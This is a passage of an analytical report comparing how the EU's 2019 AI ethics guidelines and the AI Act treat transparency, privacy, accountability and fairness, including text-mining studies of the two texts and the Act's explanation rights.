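# Transparency, privacy, accountability and fairness in the EU's AI ethics guidelines and the AI Act

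## The two documents and how they are connected

The *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* and the AI Act are the European Union's two general texts on how people should build and use artificial intelligence. An independent expert group published the Guidelines, which are voluntary, on 8 April 2019. The Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is a law that binds companies and public bodies throughout the Union. The most serious breaches can bring a company fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

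The expert group set seven requirements for trustworthy AI, among them transparency, privacy, accountability and fairness. The Act has some counterpart to each of these four, though often a narrower one, and the legislators left some matters to other laws. How much of each requirement became a legal duty, and for whose benefit, depends partly on what kind of text each document is and how loosely the law connects them.

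### How the expert group wrote the Guidelines

The Guidelines grew out of the AI strategy that the European Commission, the EU's executive, presented in April 2018. One of the strategy's three aims was an adequate ethical and legal framework. In June 2018 the Commission set up the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG) to write ethics guidelines for people who develop and deploy AI, and policy recommendations for the EU and its member states. Smuha (2019), who coordinated the group at the Commission, writes in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* that it had 52 members from 28 countries, 44 percent of them women. This insider's account also acknowledges the main worry, that signing up to voluntary principles could become an empty public relations exercise. The group therefore wanted to give practitioners something they could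 apply.

The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence published the first draft of its guidelines, *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, on 18 December 2018. According to the draft, trustworthy AI had two components, an "ethical purpose" and technical robustness. The draft contained five principles: beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy, justice and explicability. The group took them from AI4People, a project that had added explicability to four older principles of medical ethics. It then derived ten requirements from the five principles and listed them alphabetically "to stress the equal importance of all requirements".

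The consultation ran for six weeks and drew more than 500 comments. Smuha reports that some contradicted each other, above all on whether the text should discuss artificial general intelligence, which also divided the experts. The experts had also failed to agree on the draft's list of critical concerns, which included covert AI systems and the mass scoring of citizens. The Act later covered both.

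The group then cut the ten requirements to seven, mostly by merging pairs. Matched by subject, the two lists look like this:

| Draft, December 2018 | Guidelines, April 2019 |
|---|---|
| Governance of AI autonomy (human oversight); respect for human autonomy | Human agency and oversight |
| Robustness; safety | Technical robustness and safety |
| Respect for privacy; data governance | Privacy and data governance |
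| Transparency | Transparency |
| Non-discrimination; design for all | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness |
| No separate requirement | Societal and environmental well-being |
| Accountability | Accountability |

The final guidelines put privacy under the same heading as data quality, and non-discrimination under the same heading as accessibility for people with disabilities. They also add the word "fairness" to the list of requirements. In the draft, it was part of the principle of justice.

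The final text says that trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust. It then sets out four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability. Explicability means that AI processes should be open and decisions should be explainable, as far as possible, to the people they affect. The seven requirements put these principles into more practical terms, and an assessment list turns the requirements into questions for developers and deployers. Organisations tried out the list from June to December 2019, and the group presented the final version, known as ALTAI, in July 2020, according to the European Commission's page *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019).

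The group dropped the alphabetical order but kept the statement that all the requirements are equally important. It acknowledged that context and tensions between requirements would affect how people apply them. So if the Act gives some of the seven requirements more weight than others, the legislators did not take that ranking from the Guidelines.

The group also made lawfulness a separate component, but it limited its guidance to the ethical and robust components and assumed that everyone concerned would obey existing law. That law already included the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, which had only just begun to apply when the group first met. A short passage on data protection in the Guidelines is therefore poor evidence that the experts cared little about it.

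The European Commission supported the seven requirements on the day the Guidelines came out. In *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), it added that the Guidelines created no new legal obligations, though many existing EU rules already reflected one or more of the requirements. It considered the requirements applicable to all AI systems, with more effort needed where the stakes were higher. For example, an application that suggests an unsuitable book needs less supervision than one that might misdiagnose a cancer.

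### The Act and its risk tiers

The Commission had no plan for a new law on AI when it convened the experts. According to Smuha (2025), in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, the Commission changed its mind because the expert group pointed out gaps in existing law, civil society organisations demanded binding obligations, and some companies wanted legal certainty. The Commission published a White Paper in February 2020 and a full proposal in April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, reached a compromise in December 2023 and signed the text in June 2024.

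Unlike the Guidelines, the Act is also meant to let goods and services move freely within the EU. Its main legal basis is the EU's power to harmonise national rules for this purpose, and the legislators feared that each country would otherwise write its own AI law. Smuha calls the result product safety legislation at heart. As under the EU's rules for toys or medical devices, the maker must meet set requirements before selling a product. Technical standards explain how to meet them, and a conformity assessment, which the maker often carries out itself, confirms that the product complies. Most duties in a law of this kind fall on the maker.

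How heavy those duties are depends on risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page distinguishes four levels.

- **Unacceptable risk.** Article 5 bans nine practices. They include social scoring, the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Many of the bans have exceptions.
- **High risk.** A system can enter this tier by either of two routes. Annex I lists product safety laws, and an AI system that serves as a safety component in a product under those laws can count as high-risk, as can a system that is itself such a product. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as sorting job applications, scoring exams or judging whether someone should get a loan. Providers of these systems owe the Act's full set of requirements, from risk management and data quality to documentation, logs and human oversight.
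- **Limited risk.** Article 50 imposes duties of disclosure, for instance on chatbots and on systems that generate synthetic images or text. A high-risk system can carry these duties as well.
- **Minimal or no risk.** Everything else, which is most AI, faces almost no new obligations.

This approach differs from the expert group's. Under the Guidelines, a system that recommends books should still meet all seven requirements, though less strictly. The Act would normally place it in the lowest tier and would hardly address how transparent or fair it is.

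The Act also divides people by role. For software that sorts job applications, the provider is the company that develops it and sells it under its own name, and the deployer is an employer that uses it to fill a vacancy. The applicant is an affected person, someone the system helps to make a decision about. Applicants usually have no contract with the provider and may never learn its name. The provider has most of the duties for high-risk systems, and the deployer has fewer. Applicants have none, and most of the information the provider must produce goes to the employer or the authorities. Applicants can complain to the national supervisory authority if they have grounds to think that someone has broken the rules.

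General-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, do not fit this scheme well, because the same model can be used for harmless or dangerous purposes. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no rules for them, and the legislators added a separate chapter after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. Providers of these models must keep technical documentation, comply with EU copyright law and publish a summary of their training content. If a model poses a "systemic risk", its provider must also evaluate it, test it against attack, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Commission supervises these providers itself, through its AI Office.

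### What recital 27 does with the seven requirements

An EU law opens with numbered recitals, which give the legislators' reasons, followed by articles, which create the rights and duties. Where an article is ambiguous, a court may use the recitals to work out the article's purpose, but they cannot change what it provides. In *Case C-162/97*, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that a preamble "has no binding legal force" and cannot justify departing from the law's provisions.

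Nearly everything in the Act about the Guidelines is in the recitals. Under recital 7, the common rules for high-risk systems should take the Guidelines into account. Recital 27, the fullest passage, first presents the risk-based approach as the basis for binding rules, then refers to the Guidelines and names all seven requirements. It briefly describes each requirement except accountability.

The legislators also renamed the expert group's seven "requirements" "non-binding ethical principles". The expert group had kept the word "principles" for its four more abstract ideas. The legislators asked that the seven principles be translated into the design and use of AI models "when possible", and that they serve as a basis for codes of conduct. They also encouraged companies, researchers and standards bodies to take the principles into account in voluntary practices and standards.

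The passage creates no duty, partly because it is in the recitals. Its wording also sets no definite requirement and leaves the Act's binding requirements unchanged, so a company would find the passage hard to breach even if it were in an article.

The recital could still influence how a court reads an unclear article, but it contains the legislators' condensed version of the Guidelines. On fairness, for example, the recital refers to unfair biases that EU or national law prohibits, whereas the expert group wanted developers to avoid unfair bias whether or not a law forbade it.

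One article of the AI Act, Article 95, mentions ethical guidelines. Under this article, the AI Office and the member states must facilitate codes of conduct that companies can choose to adopt, and these codes may include elements of the EU's guidelines for trustworthy AI. Recital 165 likewise encourages providers and deployers of all AI systems, high-risk or not, to apply elements of the Guidelines voluntarily.

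To find out what became of a requirement in law, one has to look for articles that serve the same purpose, even if they use different terms. A match between the two texts does not prove that the article came from the Guidelines, because data protection law and product safety law contained similar ideas before either text existed. The legislators stated in recital 9 that the Act complements those laws and leaves people's existing rights and remedies intact, so a gap in the Act, like one in the Guidelines, may mean that another law already covers the point.

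### The timetable after the 2026 amendment

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties begin in stages, and the European Parliament and Council have already moved some of the dates through their *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026. The regulation appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and took effect on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Parliament had adopted its position on 16 June and the Council had followed on 29 June, although the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, dates the adoption to 29 May.

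The legislators' main reason for the delay was that national authorities, assessment bodies and harmonised standards were not in place. Harmonised standards are European technical standards, and a provider who follows them is legally presumed to comply. The Commission had requested standards for high-risk systems in May 2023. According to the European Parliament timeline, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first harmonised standard, on quality management, came out only in October 2026.

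| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Disclosure duties under Article 50 and most remaining provisions |
| 2 December 2026 | The ninth ban; marking of synthetic content by generators already on the market before 2 August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III |
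| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for the products in Annex I |

The amendment delayed the Annex III rules by sixteen months and the Annex I rules by twelve. The disclosure duties kept their original date, as the law firm Cobalt stresses, apart from the short grace period for older generators. The legislators also added the ninth ban, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. They softened a duty on all providers and deployers, which must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy instead of ensuring that it is sufficient.

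High-risk systems already on the market when the new rules take effect will mostly be exempt unless their design changes significantly. However, those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

As of December 2026, the Act's bans, disclosure duties and rules for general-purpose AI models apply. The high-risk rules, which contain many of the closest counterparts to what the expert group wrote about records, data quality, bias and oversight, do not apply yet. On those points one can compare the Guidelines only with the Act's wording, because no provider has had to comply.

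## What counts of words and themes can show about emphasis

Several researchers have studied the Guidelines, the Act and similar texts by counting how often a word occurs, how many documents mention a principle or how many passages deal with a theme. The "weight" a text gives to a principle can mean three different things, and whether these counts measure it depends on which meaning is used.

Frequency is how often a text mentions a principle. Coverage is how much of the text's subject matter the principle takes up. Strength is what the text obliges someone to do, and what happens if they don't. A principle can score high on one measure and low on another. For example, legislators can repeat an idea throughout the recitals without creating a duty, and they can ban a practice in a single sentence.

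*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026), a study of 684 enacted and proposed federal documents, uses two separate measures for each risk. Breadth is the share of documents that mention the risk, and depth is the share of those documents that discuss it in substance. Together, the two figures still mainly measure what the researchers call "documentary attention", since a bill that never passed counts as much as a law in force.

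### Surveys of ethics guidelines

Transparency, fairness, accountability and privacy came to look like universal principles partly because researchers counted how many ethics documents mention them. In the best-known survey, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 documents, including the Guidelines, from companies, governments, research institutes and non-profit organisations, and sorted the contents into eleven principles. Transparency appeared in 73 documents, justice and fairness in 68, responsibility (which included accountability) in 60, and privacy in 47. No principle appeared in all 84.

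In a count of documents, a text that mentions privacy once adds as much to the total as the Norwegian data protection authority's report on AI and privacy, which was in the sample. The totals also depend on how terms are grouped. Jobin and colleagues put "remedy" and "redress" under justice and fairness, but the EU's expert group put redress under accountability. If they had followed the expert group, the total for fairness might have been lower and the total for accountability higher.

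They also found that the documents used the same terms for different things. To provide transparency, some called for companies to disclose source code, and others called for information about the system's limitations or its use of data. Data protection offices and non-profit organisations mostly proposed audits, while technical solutions came mostly from the private sector.

Later surveys found the same principles near the top, but in a different order. *Worldwide AI Ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2024) summarises two that used smaller, more selective samples. Hagendorff's *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) covered just over twenty documents that had mattered in international debate, and Fjeld and colleagues (2020) covered 36 prominent ones. *Mapping AI Ethics* (Gornet, Delarue and colleagues, 2024) used a larger, less selective sample of 436 charters and manifestos. The table gives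 the share of documents in which each team found each principle.

| Survey | Documents | Transparency | Fairness | Accountability | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobin and colleagues | 84 | 87% | 81% | 71% | 56% |
| Hagendorff | Just over 20 | 68% | 77% | 77% | 77% |
| Fjeld and colleagues | 36 | 94% | 100% | 97% | 97% |
| Gornet and colleagues | 436 | 59% | 18% | 35% | 24% |

Transparency comes first in two of the surveys and last in the other two. *The Different Faces of AI Ethics Across the World* (2022) ranks it first in Europe, Asia and North America, with accountability second in Asia. Because the rankings vary so much, they cannot show that one of the four principles matters more to guideline writers than the others.

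The low figures in the bottom row presumably reflect the rule for matching documents to keywords, so they are not evidence that interest in fairness collapsed. Gornet and colleagues selected documents by computer, using the keywords that Jobin and colleagues had listed, and this gave 78 documents for justice and fairness and 106 for privacy. But they also report that "fair" or "fairness" appears in 72 percent of the 436 documents (about 314) and "privacy" in 305. As they point out, Jobin and colleagues drew up the list for human readers, who could decide case by case whether a word fitted the principle. A program cannot do that as easily. The software Gornet and colleagues used also discarded every word of fewer than three letters, including "AI".

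Corrêa and colleagues' survey covered 200 documents from 37 countries and identified 17 principles. According to Nanowerk's *Researchers measure global consensus over the ethical use of AI*, most of the documents valued privacy, transparency and accountability, but most also offered no practical methods and did not call for binding law. Agreeing on principles is easy without those commitments. Gornet and colleagues' survey, the largest of these, excluded binding texts, so it does not measure which principles legislators adopt.

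### Themes in the Guidelines and the Act

Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering AI Governance Themes in EU Policies using BERTopic and Thematic Analysis*, compared the two EU texts directly. They studied eight documents. Four are by the expert group, including the Guidelines and the ALTAI assessment list. The other four are the Act, the code of practice for general-purpose AI models, and two sets of Commission guidelines on applying the Act, one on its bans and one on general-purpose AI models.

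A legal researcher first coded the Guidelines and the Act by hand, tagging passages with themes and creating a new theme whenever one seemed necessary. This produced 52 themes in the Guidelines and 59 in the Act, many of them shared. The Act is far longer, so the similar totals suggest that it covers a comparable range of subjects in more detail. But the totals depend on how finely one person divided the themes. Another researcher might have split "data" into five themes or merged "bias" with "discrimination".

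The team then applied BERTopic, a program that finds groups of similar passages, to all eight documents. The procedure has six steps:

1. The researchers split each document into sentences and treat each sentence as a small document, because topic models are designed for large collections.
2. They convert the text to lower case and remove numbers, punctuation and single letters.
3. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers, even if they share few words.
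4. BERTopic shortens these lists and puts sentences with similar numbers into the same cluster.
5. It lists the most characteristic words of each cluster, leaving out words such as "the" and "of".
6. Two researchers independently assign up to three themes to each cluster, then agree on a final version.

Grouping the sentences produced 227 clusters, of which 28 came from the Guidelines and 70 from the Act. The researchers found about 14 percent of the 227 too incoherent to interpret. The Act has more clusters partly because it is longer and so has more sentences to group. Once labelled, the clusters gave 27 themes for the Guidelines and 47 for the Act. That is 20 more for the Act, whereas hand coding found only seven more.

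The hand coding and BERTopic are not fully independent checks on each other. Golpayegani and colleagues chose BERTopic over an older program, LDA, after comparing the output of both with their hand coding. They then used the same hand coding to validate BERTopic.

They also list each document's key themes. Only compliance, risk and oversight appear in both lists under the same name. The next table groups the other relevant labels under the four principles, though their placement is a matter of judgement.

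| Principle | Key themes in the Guidelines | Key themes in the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | None | Traceability; documentation |
| Privacy | Privacy | Data protection; data governance |
| Accountability | None | Regulatory enforcement; monitoring; market surveillance; AI value chain |
| Fairness | Fairness; bias; diversity and inclusion | Discrimination |

Neither list of key themes contains the word "transparency" or "accountability", although both are among the Guidelines' seven requirements and have their own headings there. Since a principle can be central to a document and still be missing from its list, the absence of either word from the Act's list is weak evidence that the legislators dropped that principle.

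A better explanation is that the Act's list splits the principles into procedures. Traceability and documentation, for example, provide part of what the expert group meant by transparency. The group also meant explaining a decision to the person it affects, but no label in the list corresponds to that. The missing label is a reason to look for a gap in the Act, but only the articles can confirm one.

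A year later, in *What Does AI Success Look Like?*, the same team (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026) studied 13 documents from the EU and other international bodies and coded six of them by hand. The key codes for the Act were risk, fundamental rights, human oversight, health and safety, transparency and privacy. For the Guidelines they were trustworthy AI, fundamental rights, ethical AI, society and robustness. Taken literally, these lists would mean that the Act gives more prominence to transparency and privacy than the Guidelines do. In the team's earlier lists for the same two texts, privacy appeared under the Guidelines and transparency under neither.

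The 2026 paper is more definite about accountability. The researchers found it less prevalent in the Act and related documents than in the expert group's work, and concluded that enforcement, compliance and the AI value chain (the series of companies that develop, supply and use a system) had replaced it. This fits recital 27, which describes every requirement except accountability. But these themes only partly replace it. The expert group's assessment list connects accountability with audits, risk management and redress for people whom a system has harmed, and an authority can enforce a law and fine a company without giving those people any redress.

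In their 2025 paper, Golpayegani and colleagues describe a general shift from "aspirational ethical AI" to "operationalised legal AI". Attention to risk and data protection stayed constant, while environmental effects and the future of work received less. Much of the shift reflects the kind of document they were reading. Unlike a voluntary guideline, a law needs rules on enforcement, so a theme called "regulatory enforcement" would have appeared regardless of the legislators' views on ethics. In addition, 62 of the later group's 151 clusters come from the Commission's guidelines on the bans, which deal at length with surveillance, biometrics and manipulation. These subjects are therefore more prominent in the later period than they would be in the Act alone.

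### Word counts in the Act

Counting words requires no clusters or labels, so it can seem more objective. In *AI regulation in the EU, the US and China*, Prenga (2024) counted the words in the Act, a US executive order of October 2023 and China's rules on generative AI. In the 88,814-word version of the Act that Prenga used, the most frequent words, excluding ones such as "the", were "AI" (1,532 times), "systems" (760) and "regulation" (741). "Risk" came fourth (594 times, or about 67 per 10,000 words), "market" ninth (400, or about 45) and "data" tenth (385, or about 43).

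None of the four principles is in the top ten, so none of the words "transparency", "privacy", "accountability" and "fairness" occurs more than 385 times. Prenga's tables do not show how often each one occurs. Prenga did not count words in the Guidelines, and Golpayegani and colleagues report themes, not word totals. These studies therefore offer no direct comparison of how often the four words occur in the two texts.

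Prenga assumes that the more often a term occurs in a text, the more important it is there. The phrase counts in the same paper show why this assumption is risky.

| Word | Occurrences | Per 10,000 words | Occurrences of a common phrase containing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| risk | 594 | 67 | "high risk": 442 |
| high | 476 | 54 | "high risk": 442 |
| purpose | 407 | 46 | "general purpose": 228 |
| market | 400 | 45 | "market surveillance": 175 |
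| data | 385 | 43 | "European Data Protection Supervisor": 18 |

The phrase "high risk" accounts for about three quarters of the occurrences of "risk" and more than nine tenths of those of "high". In most of these cases it is probably just the name of a legal category. A sentence requiring the provider of a high-risk AI system to keep documentation is about documentation, but it still adds one to the count for "risk". Without the phrase, "risk" occurs 152 times, or 17 times per 10,000 words instead of 67. Including the plural "risks" would raise that figure, but Prenga counted singular and plural forms as separate words.

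"Market" presents a similar problem. In EU product law, "market surveillance" is the standard term for public authorities' checks that products on sale comply with the rules. Prenga takes the phrase as a possible sign that the EU wants to "keep market development under surveillance and control" and to protect its smaller companies from large foreign ones. The EU may have such aims, but its use of a standard legal term is not evidence of them.

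Of the four principles, privacy seems the easiest to track by counting a single word, "data", but that count also includes uses that aren't only about privacy. Prenga also counted the words that occur within seven words of "data" and found "personal" 121 times, "protection" 110 times and "biometric" 79 times, so much of the Act's discussion of data concerns personal data. The word also covers the material that developers use to train and test a system, and rules on the quality of that material serve fairness and accuracy as well as privacy.

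Prenga's percentages also need care because they are shares of the combined count of the ten listed words, not of the whole text. "Authorities" has a share of about 5 percent in one list, and Prenga writes that this word and related terms make up around 5 percent of the document. But the word's 270 occurrences are only about 0.3 percent of the document's 88,814 words.

Prenga probably counted the draft from early 2024 rather than the published Act, since the paper quotes a recital numbered 60n and the published recitals run from 1 to 180. According to the MIAI AI-Regulation Chair's *Tools for Navigating the EU AI Act* (2024), that draft still awaited final numbering and linguistic changes. Those changes are unlikely to have altered the totals much, but the totals also predate the 2026 amendment.

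A short note from Stanford Law School in 2022 went further than Prenga. It charted key terms in the proposed Act, selected because they seemed to reveal how the drafters thought, and concluded that "fear remains a dominating driver in AI discourse". But words for danger are common in any product safety law, so finding out whether the drafters were unusually fearful would require comparing the Act with other product safety laws.

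### Coverage and the strength of a duty

Even for a single text, the topics researchers find depend heavily on their method. *Topic Modelling on the European AI Act* (Carbone, Berton and colleagues, 2025) divided the Act into 2,594 numbered paragraphs and sorted them by topic in three ways. BERTopic produced six topics. LDA, which treats each paragraph as a mixture of topics and each topic as a mixture of words, produced ten. ChatGPT, given a one-sentence instruction and no limit on the number of topics, produced five.

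For BERTopic and LDA, the researchers tried every number of topics from five to ten and kept the one whose keywords were most similar to each other. For LDA this was ten, the maximum, so a wider range might have produced more topics. Golpayegani and colleagues used BERTopic without such a limit and found 70 clusters in the same law. The number of topics therefore depends more on the settings than on the content of the Act.

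All three methods produced at least one topic on each of biometric identification, general-purpose models and conformity assessment, which makes these subjects more credible. None of the words "transparency", "privacy", "accountability" and "fairness" appears among the ten keywords of any of the 21 topics. This supports the view that the Act is organised around products, procedures and authorities instead of ethical principles. The principles may still have legal force, because a rule on conformity assessment may enforce one of them.

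Carbone and colleagues also checked some of the results by hand and found them mixed. One recital gives large generative models as a typical example of general-purpose AI, but none of the top keywords for its assigned topic appear in the recital. Some topics do not correspond to a subject. One of LDA's ten topics has keywords such as "2008", "2014", "repealing" and "amending", which suggests that the program grouped references to other laws.

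The two smallest topics show most clearly why the amount of text on a topic is not a measure of its legal effect. Each contains fewer than ten of the 2,594 paragraphs. The keywords of one include "turnover", "worldwide" and "whichever higher", the language of the Act's fines, which set how much a company can lose by breaking the law. Those of the other include "military", "defence" and "national security", areas that the legislators largely excluded from the Act, leaving whole classes of AI systems outside its reach.

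More sophisticated scoring does not remove this difficulty. In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) score AI policies on five attributes: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy. They acknowledge that any such framework involves value judgements about what to measure and how to weigh it. Theirs has no separate score for transparency or privacy, so a law's disclosure duties could only count towards one of the five attributes. They also state that their scores measure emphasis, not whether a policy works.

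Other researchers compare the meaning of whole texts. *Semantic Alignment Between Normative Theories of Ethics and the European Union* (2026) uses embeddings to measure how closely the Act resembles writings on virtue ethics, duty-based ethics and consequentialism. The researchers present the scores as comparative, not causal. A similarity score for the Guidelines and the Act would need the same caution, since both could have drawn on older law.

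Deoda and Natani (2026), in *Tracing the Moving Target*, come closest to measuring strength, because they separate legal acts from preparatory documents. They searched the EU's legal database for texts from January 2018 to April 2025 that contained any of 15 phrases, such as "trustworthy AI" or "fair AI", and found more than 500. "Trustworthy AI" appeared in 149, but only about 15 to 20 percent of these were legal acts. "Explainable AI" and "fair AI" appeared mostly around 2020 to 2022, and their use then levelled off or declined. Only a handful of documents used "fair AI", and all of them were legal acts.

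Even the figures for legal acts are inflated, because Deoda and Natani include proposals for directives and the European Parliament's legislative resolutions, which do not bind companies. The larger problem is that they searched for slogans such as "fair AI". A law can require providers to examine their training data for bias without using that phrase. The search would miss this duty, even though such a duty does more for fairness than a resolution that repeats the phrase throughout.

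## Transparency as records and explanations

The theme studies found traceability and documentation in the Act, but no theme for explaining a decision to the person it affects. Article 86 does contain a right to such an explanation, but it is a single article with several conditions. The duties to keep records and to inform business customers are far more detailed.

### What the expert group meant by transparency

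The Guidelines' transparency requirement rests on the principle of explicability. Organisations should keep processes open, make decisions explainable, and communicate what an AI system can do and what it is for. The expert group gave a practical reason: "Without such information, a decision cannot be duly contested." If a bank turns someone down because of a debt they have already repaid, that person cannot correct the mistake unless they learn that the debt counted against them.

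The transparency requirement covers the data, the system and the business model, and the group divided it into traceability, explainability and communication. Traceability means documenting the data sets, how they were gathered and labelled, the algorithms and the system's decisions well enough to find out later why a decision was wrong. Explainability covers both the technical process and the human choices around it, such as why an organisation uses the system and how much it relies on the results. People whose lives a system significantly affects should be able to demand a timely explanation suited to their expertise. Communication means telling people that they are dealing with an AI system and informing users of its accuracy and limits. The Act's notices about chatbots and deepfakes correspond to communication.

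Much of this was older than the Guidelines. *Modelling GDPR-Compliant Explanations for Trustworthy AI* (Sovrano, Vitali and Palmirani, 2021) calls the requirement "clearly inspired" by Articles 13, 14, 15 and 22 of the GDPR, which already gave people some rights to information about automated decisions.

The expert group conceded that it is not always possible to explain why a model produced a particular output, and called the algorithms in such cases "black boxes". *Complying with the EU AI Act* (Seifi, Sukianto and colleagues, 2025) defines a black-box model as one whose inputs and outputs people can observe but whose inner workings they cannot understand by examining its parameters. Neural networks are the usual example. A person can follow how each input changes the result of an interpretable model, such as a decision tree or a linear regression.

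The group proposed a fallback for black boxes. Organisations might have to provide traceability, auditability and clear communication about the system's capabilities instead of an explanation, provided that the system as a whole respects fundamental rights. How much they must provide depends on the context and on how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. The fallback shifts the benefit towards auditors, who can learn a good deal from records that a person turned down by the system will never see. The Act's duties for high-risk systems are closer to this fallback than to the main rule.

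According to Seifi and colleagues, AI researchers also have no standard definitions of "explainability" and "interpretability", and some use the two words interchangeably. Article 3 of the Act contains a long list of definitions, but it has no entry for "transparency" or "explanation".

### Who receives the information under the Act

*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's text of the Act with each change marked, shows that the 2026 amendment left the main transparency duties for high-risk systems largely intact. These duties have different audiences.

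Article 11 requires the provider to draw up technical documentation before selling the system. Its purpose is to show authorities and assessment bodies that the system complies. Annex IV lists the contents, and they come close to what the expert group meant by traceability. The provider must describe:

- the general logic of the system, what it optimises for and how much the different parameters matter
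- where the training data came from, and how people selected, labelled and cleaned them
- the tests, with dated and signed reports, including measures of potentially discriminatory effects
- the trade-offs the provider made in order to comply.

The provider keeps this file available to the authorities for ten years. Small companies may use a simplified form, and the amendment extended that option to small mid-caps, which are somewhat larger.

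Under Article 12, the system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs are meant to help identify risks and major modifications, help the provider monitor the system after sale and help the deployer monitor its operation. The Act does not list explaining a decision to someone as a purpose. It prescribes minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where the logs must show when the system was used, which database it searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result. It sets no such minimum for a system that scores borrowers, so the logs may not contain enough to reconstruct a particular refusal. Providers and deployers must normally keep the logs they control for at least six months, which may be too short for an applicant who takes a year to bring a case.

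The transparency that Article 13 requires is for deployers. The provider must design the system so that deployers can "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately", and must supply instructions for use. These cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, the circumstances in which it may create risks, and the human oversight it needs. The provider has to describe the system's performance for particular groups only "when appropriate", and its technical ability to provide information that helps explain an output only "where applicable". A provider whose system has no such ability could argue that it has nothing to describe. Seifi and colleagues consider the Act's obligations still too abstract to translate directly into technical requirements, and expect standards bodies to turn them into tests and metrics.

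Article 26 extends transparency to people outside these organisations. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace. Deployers of Annex III systems that make or help make decisions about people must also tell those people that they are subject to the system. The article does not require deployers to tell them anything more. Under Recital 93, the notice should also include the system's purpose, the type of decision and the right to an explanation, but recitals do not create legal duties.

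| Article | Who provides the information | Who receives it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Provider | Authorities and assessment bodies | Design, data, tests and risk management |
| 12 | The system, automatically | Provider and deployer; authorities on request | Records of events |
| 13 | Provider | Deployer | Instructions, accuracy and limits |
| 26 | Deployer | Workers; people subject to a decision | The fact that a high-risk system is in use |
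| 86 | Deployer | An affected person who asks | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |

Most of the information therefore goes to firms and regulators. It may still protect people who never read it. A regulator with the test reports can notice that a system rejects one group too often, which no single applicant could discover. But this protection depends on the regulator choosing to look. Applicants cannot use the file to make their own case, and Article 78 obliges the regulator to keep trade secrets and source code confidential.

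### The right to an explanation in Article 86

Article 86 gives an affected person the right to obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of two things: what part the AI system played in reaching the decision, and "the main elements of the decision taken". It applies if all of these conditions hold:

1. The deployer took the decision on the basis of output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure.
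2. The decision has legal effects on the person or affects them in a similarly significant way.
3. The person considers that this harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.
4. No exception follows from EU law, or from national law that complies with EU law.
5. EU law does not already provide the same right elsewhere.

The first condition is broad enough to include human decisions made "on the basis of" an output, so a deployer cannot avoid the article merely by having an employee sign the decision letter. The third condition depends on what the person considers harmful, so they do not have to prove the harm before they have the information.

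The article has considerable gaps. It does not cover systems that are high-risk only because they are part of a product under Annex I, such as a medical device. It also excludes systems that a provider has classified as not high-risk under an exception to Annex III, unless an authority disagrees. The person has to request the explanation, and the article sets no deadline for providing it. The article places no duty on the provider, who may be the only one who knows how the system works, and gives the person no right to have the decision reviewed or changed. If the explanation reveals a mistake, the only remedy in the Act itself is a complaint to the supervisory authority.

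The text doesn't make clear whether people can use the Article 86 right to an explanation yet. In Osborne Clarke's version, Article 113 postpones Articles 11, 12, 13 and 26 to December 2027 for Annex III systems but not Article 86, which therefore applies from the general date of 2 August 2026. On a literal reading, a deployer must already answer requests. It could argue, however, that no system is high-risk yet because Article 6, which determines which systems are, is also postponed. Either reading is defensible. The exemption for high-risk systems already on the market also covers the whole Act apart from the bans, so a private bank that keeps an older scoring system without significant design changes may never have to give anyone an explanation under Article 86.

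### What data protection law adds

The GDPR's rules apply to personal data in all sectors. Articles 13 and 14 require the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, to tell people about certain automated decisions without waiting for a request. Article 13 applies when the controller collected the data from the person, and Article 14 when it got them elsewhere. Article 15 lets people request the information. Under all three articles, the controller must provide "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and expected consequences of the processing.

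These are mainly decisions under Article 22, which restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may take such a decision only if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the basis is contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

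A credit agency could once argue that it made no decision based "solely" on automated processing, because it only calculated a score and the bank made the decision. The Court of Justice closed much of this gap in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* reports that producing the score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract.

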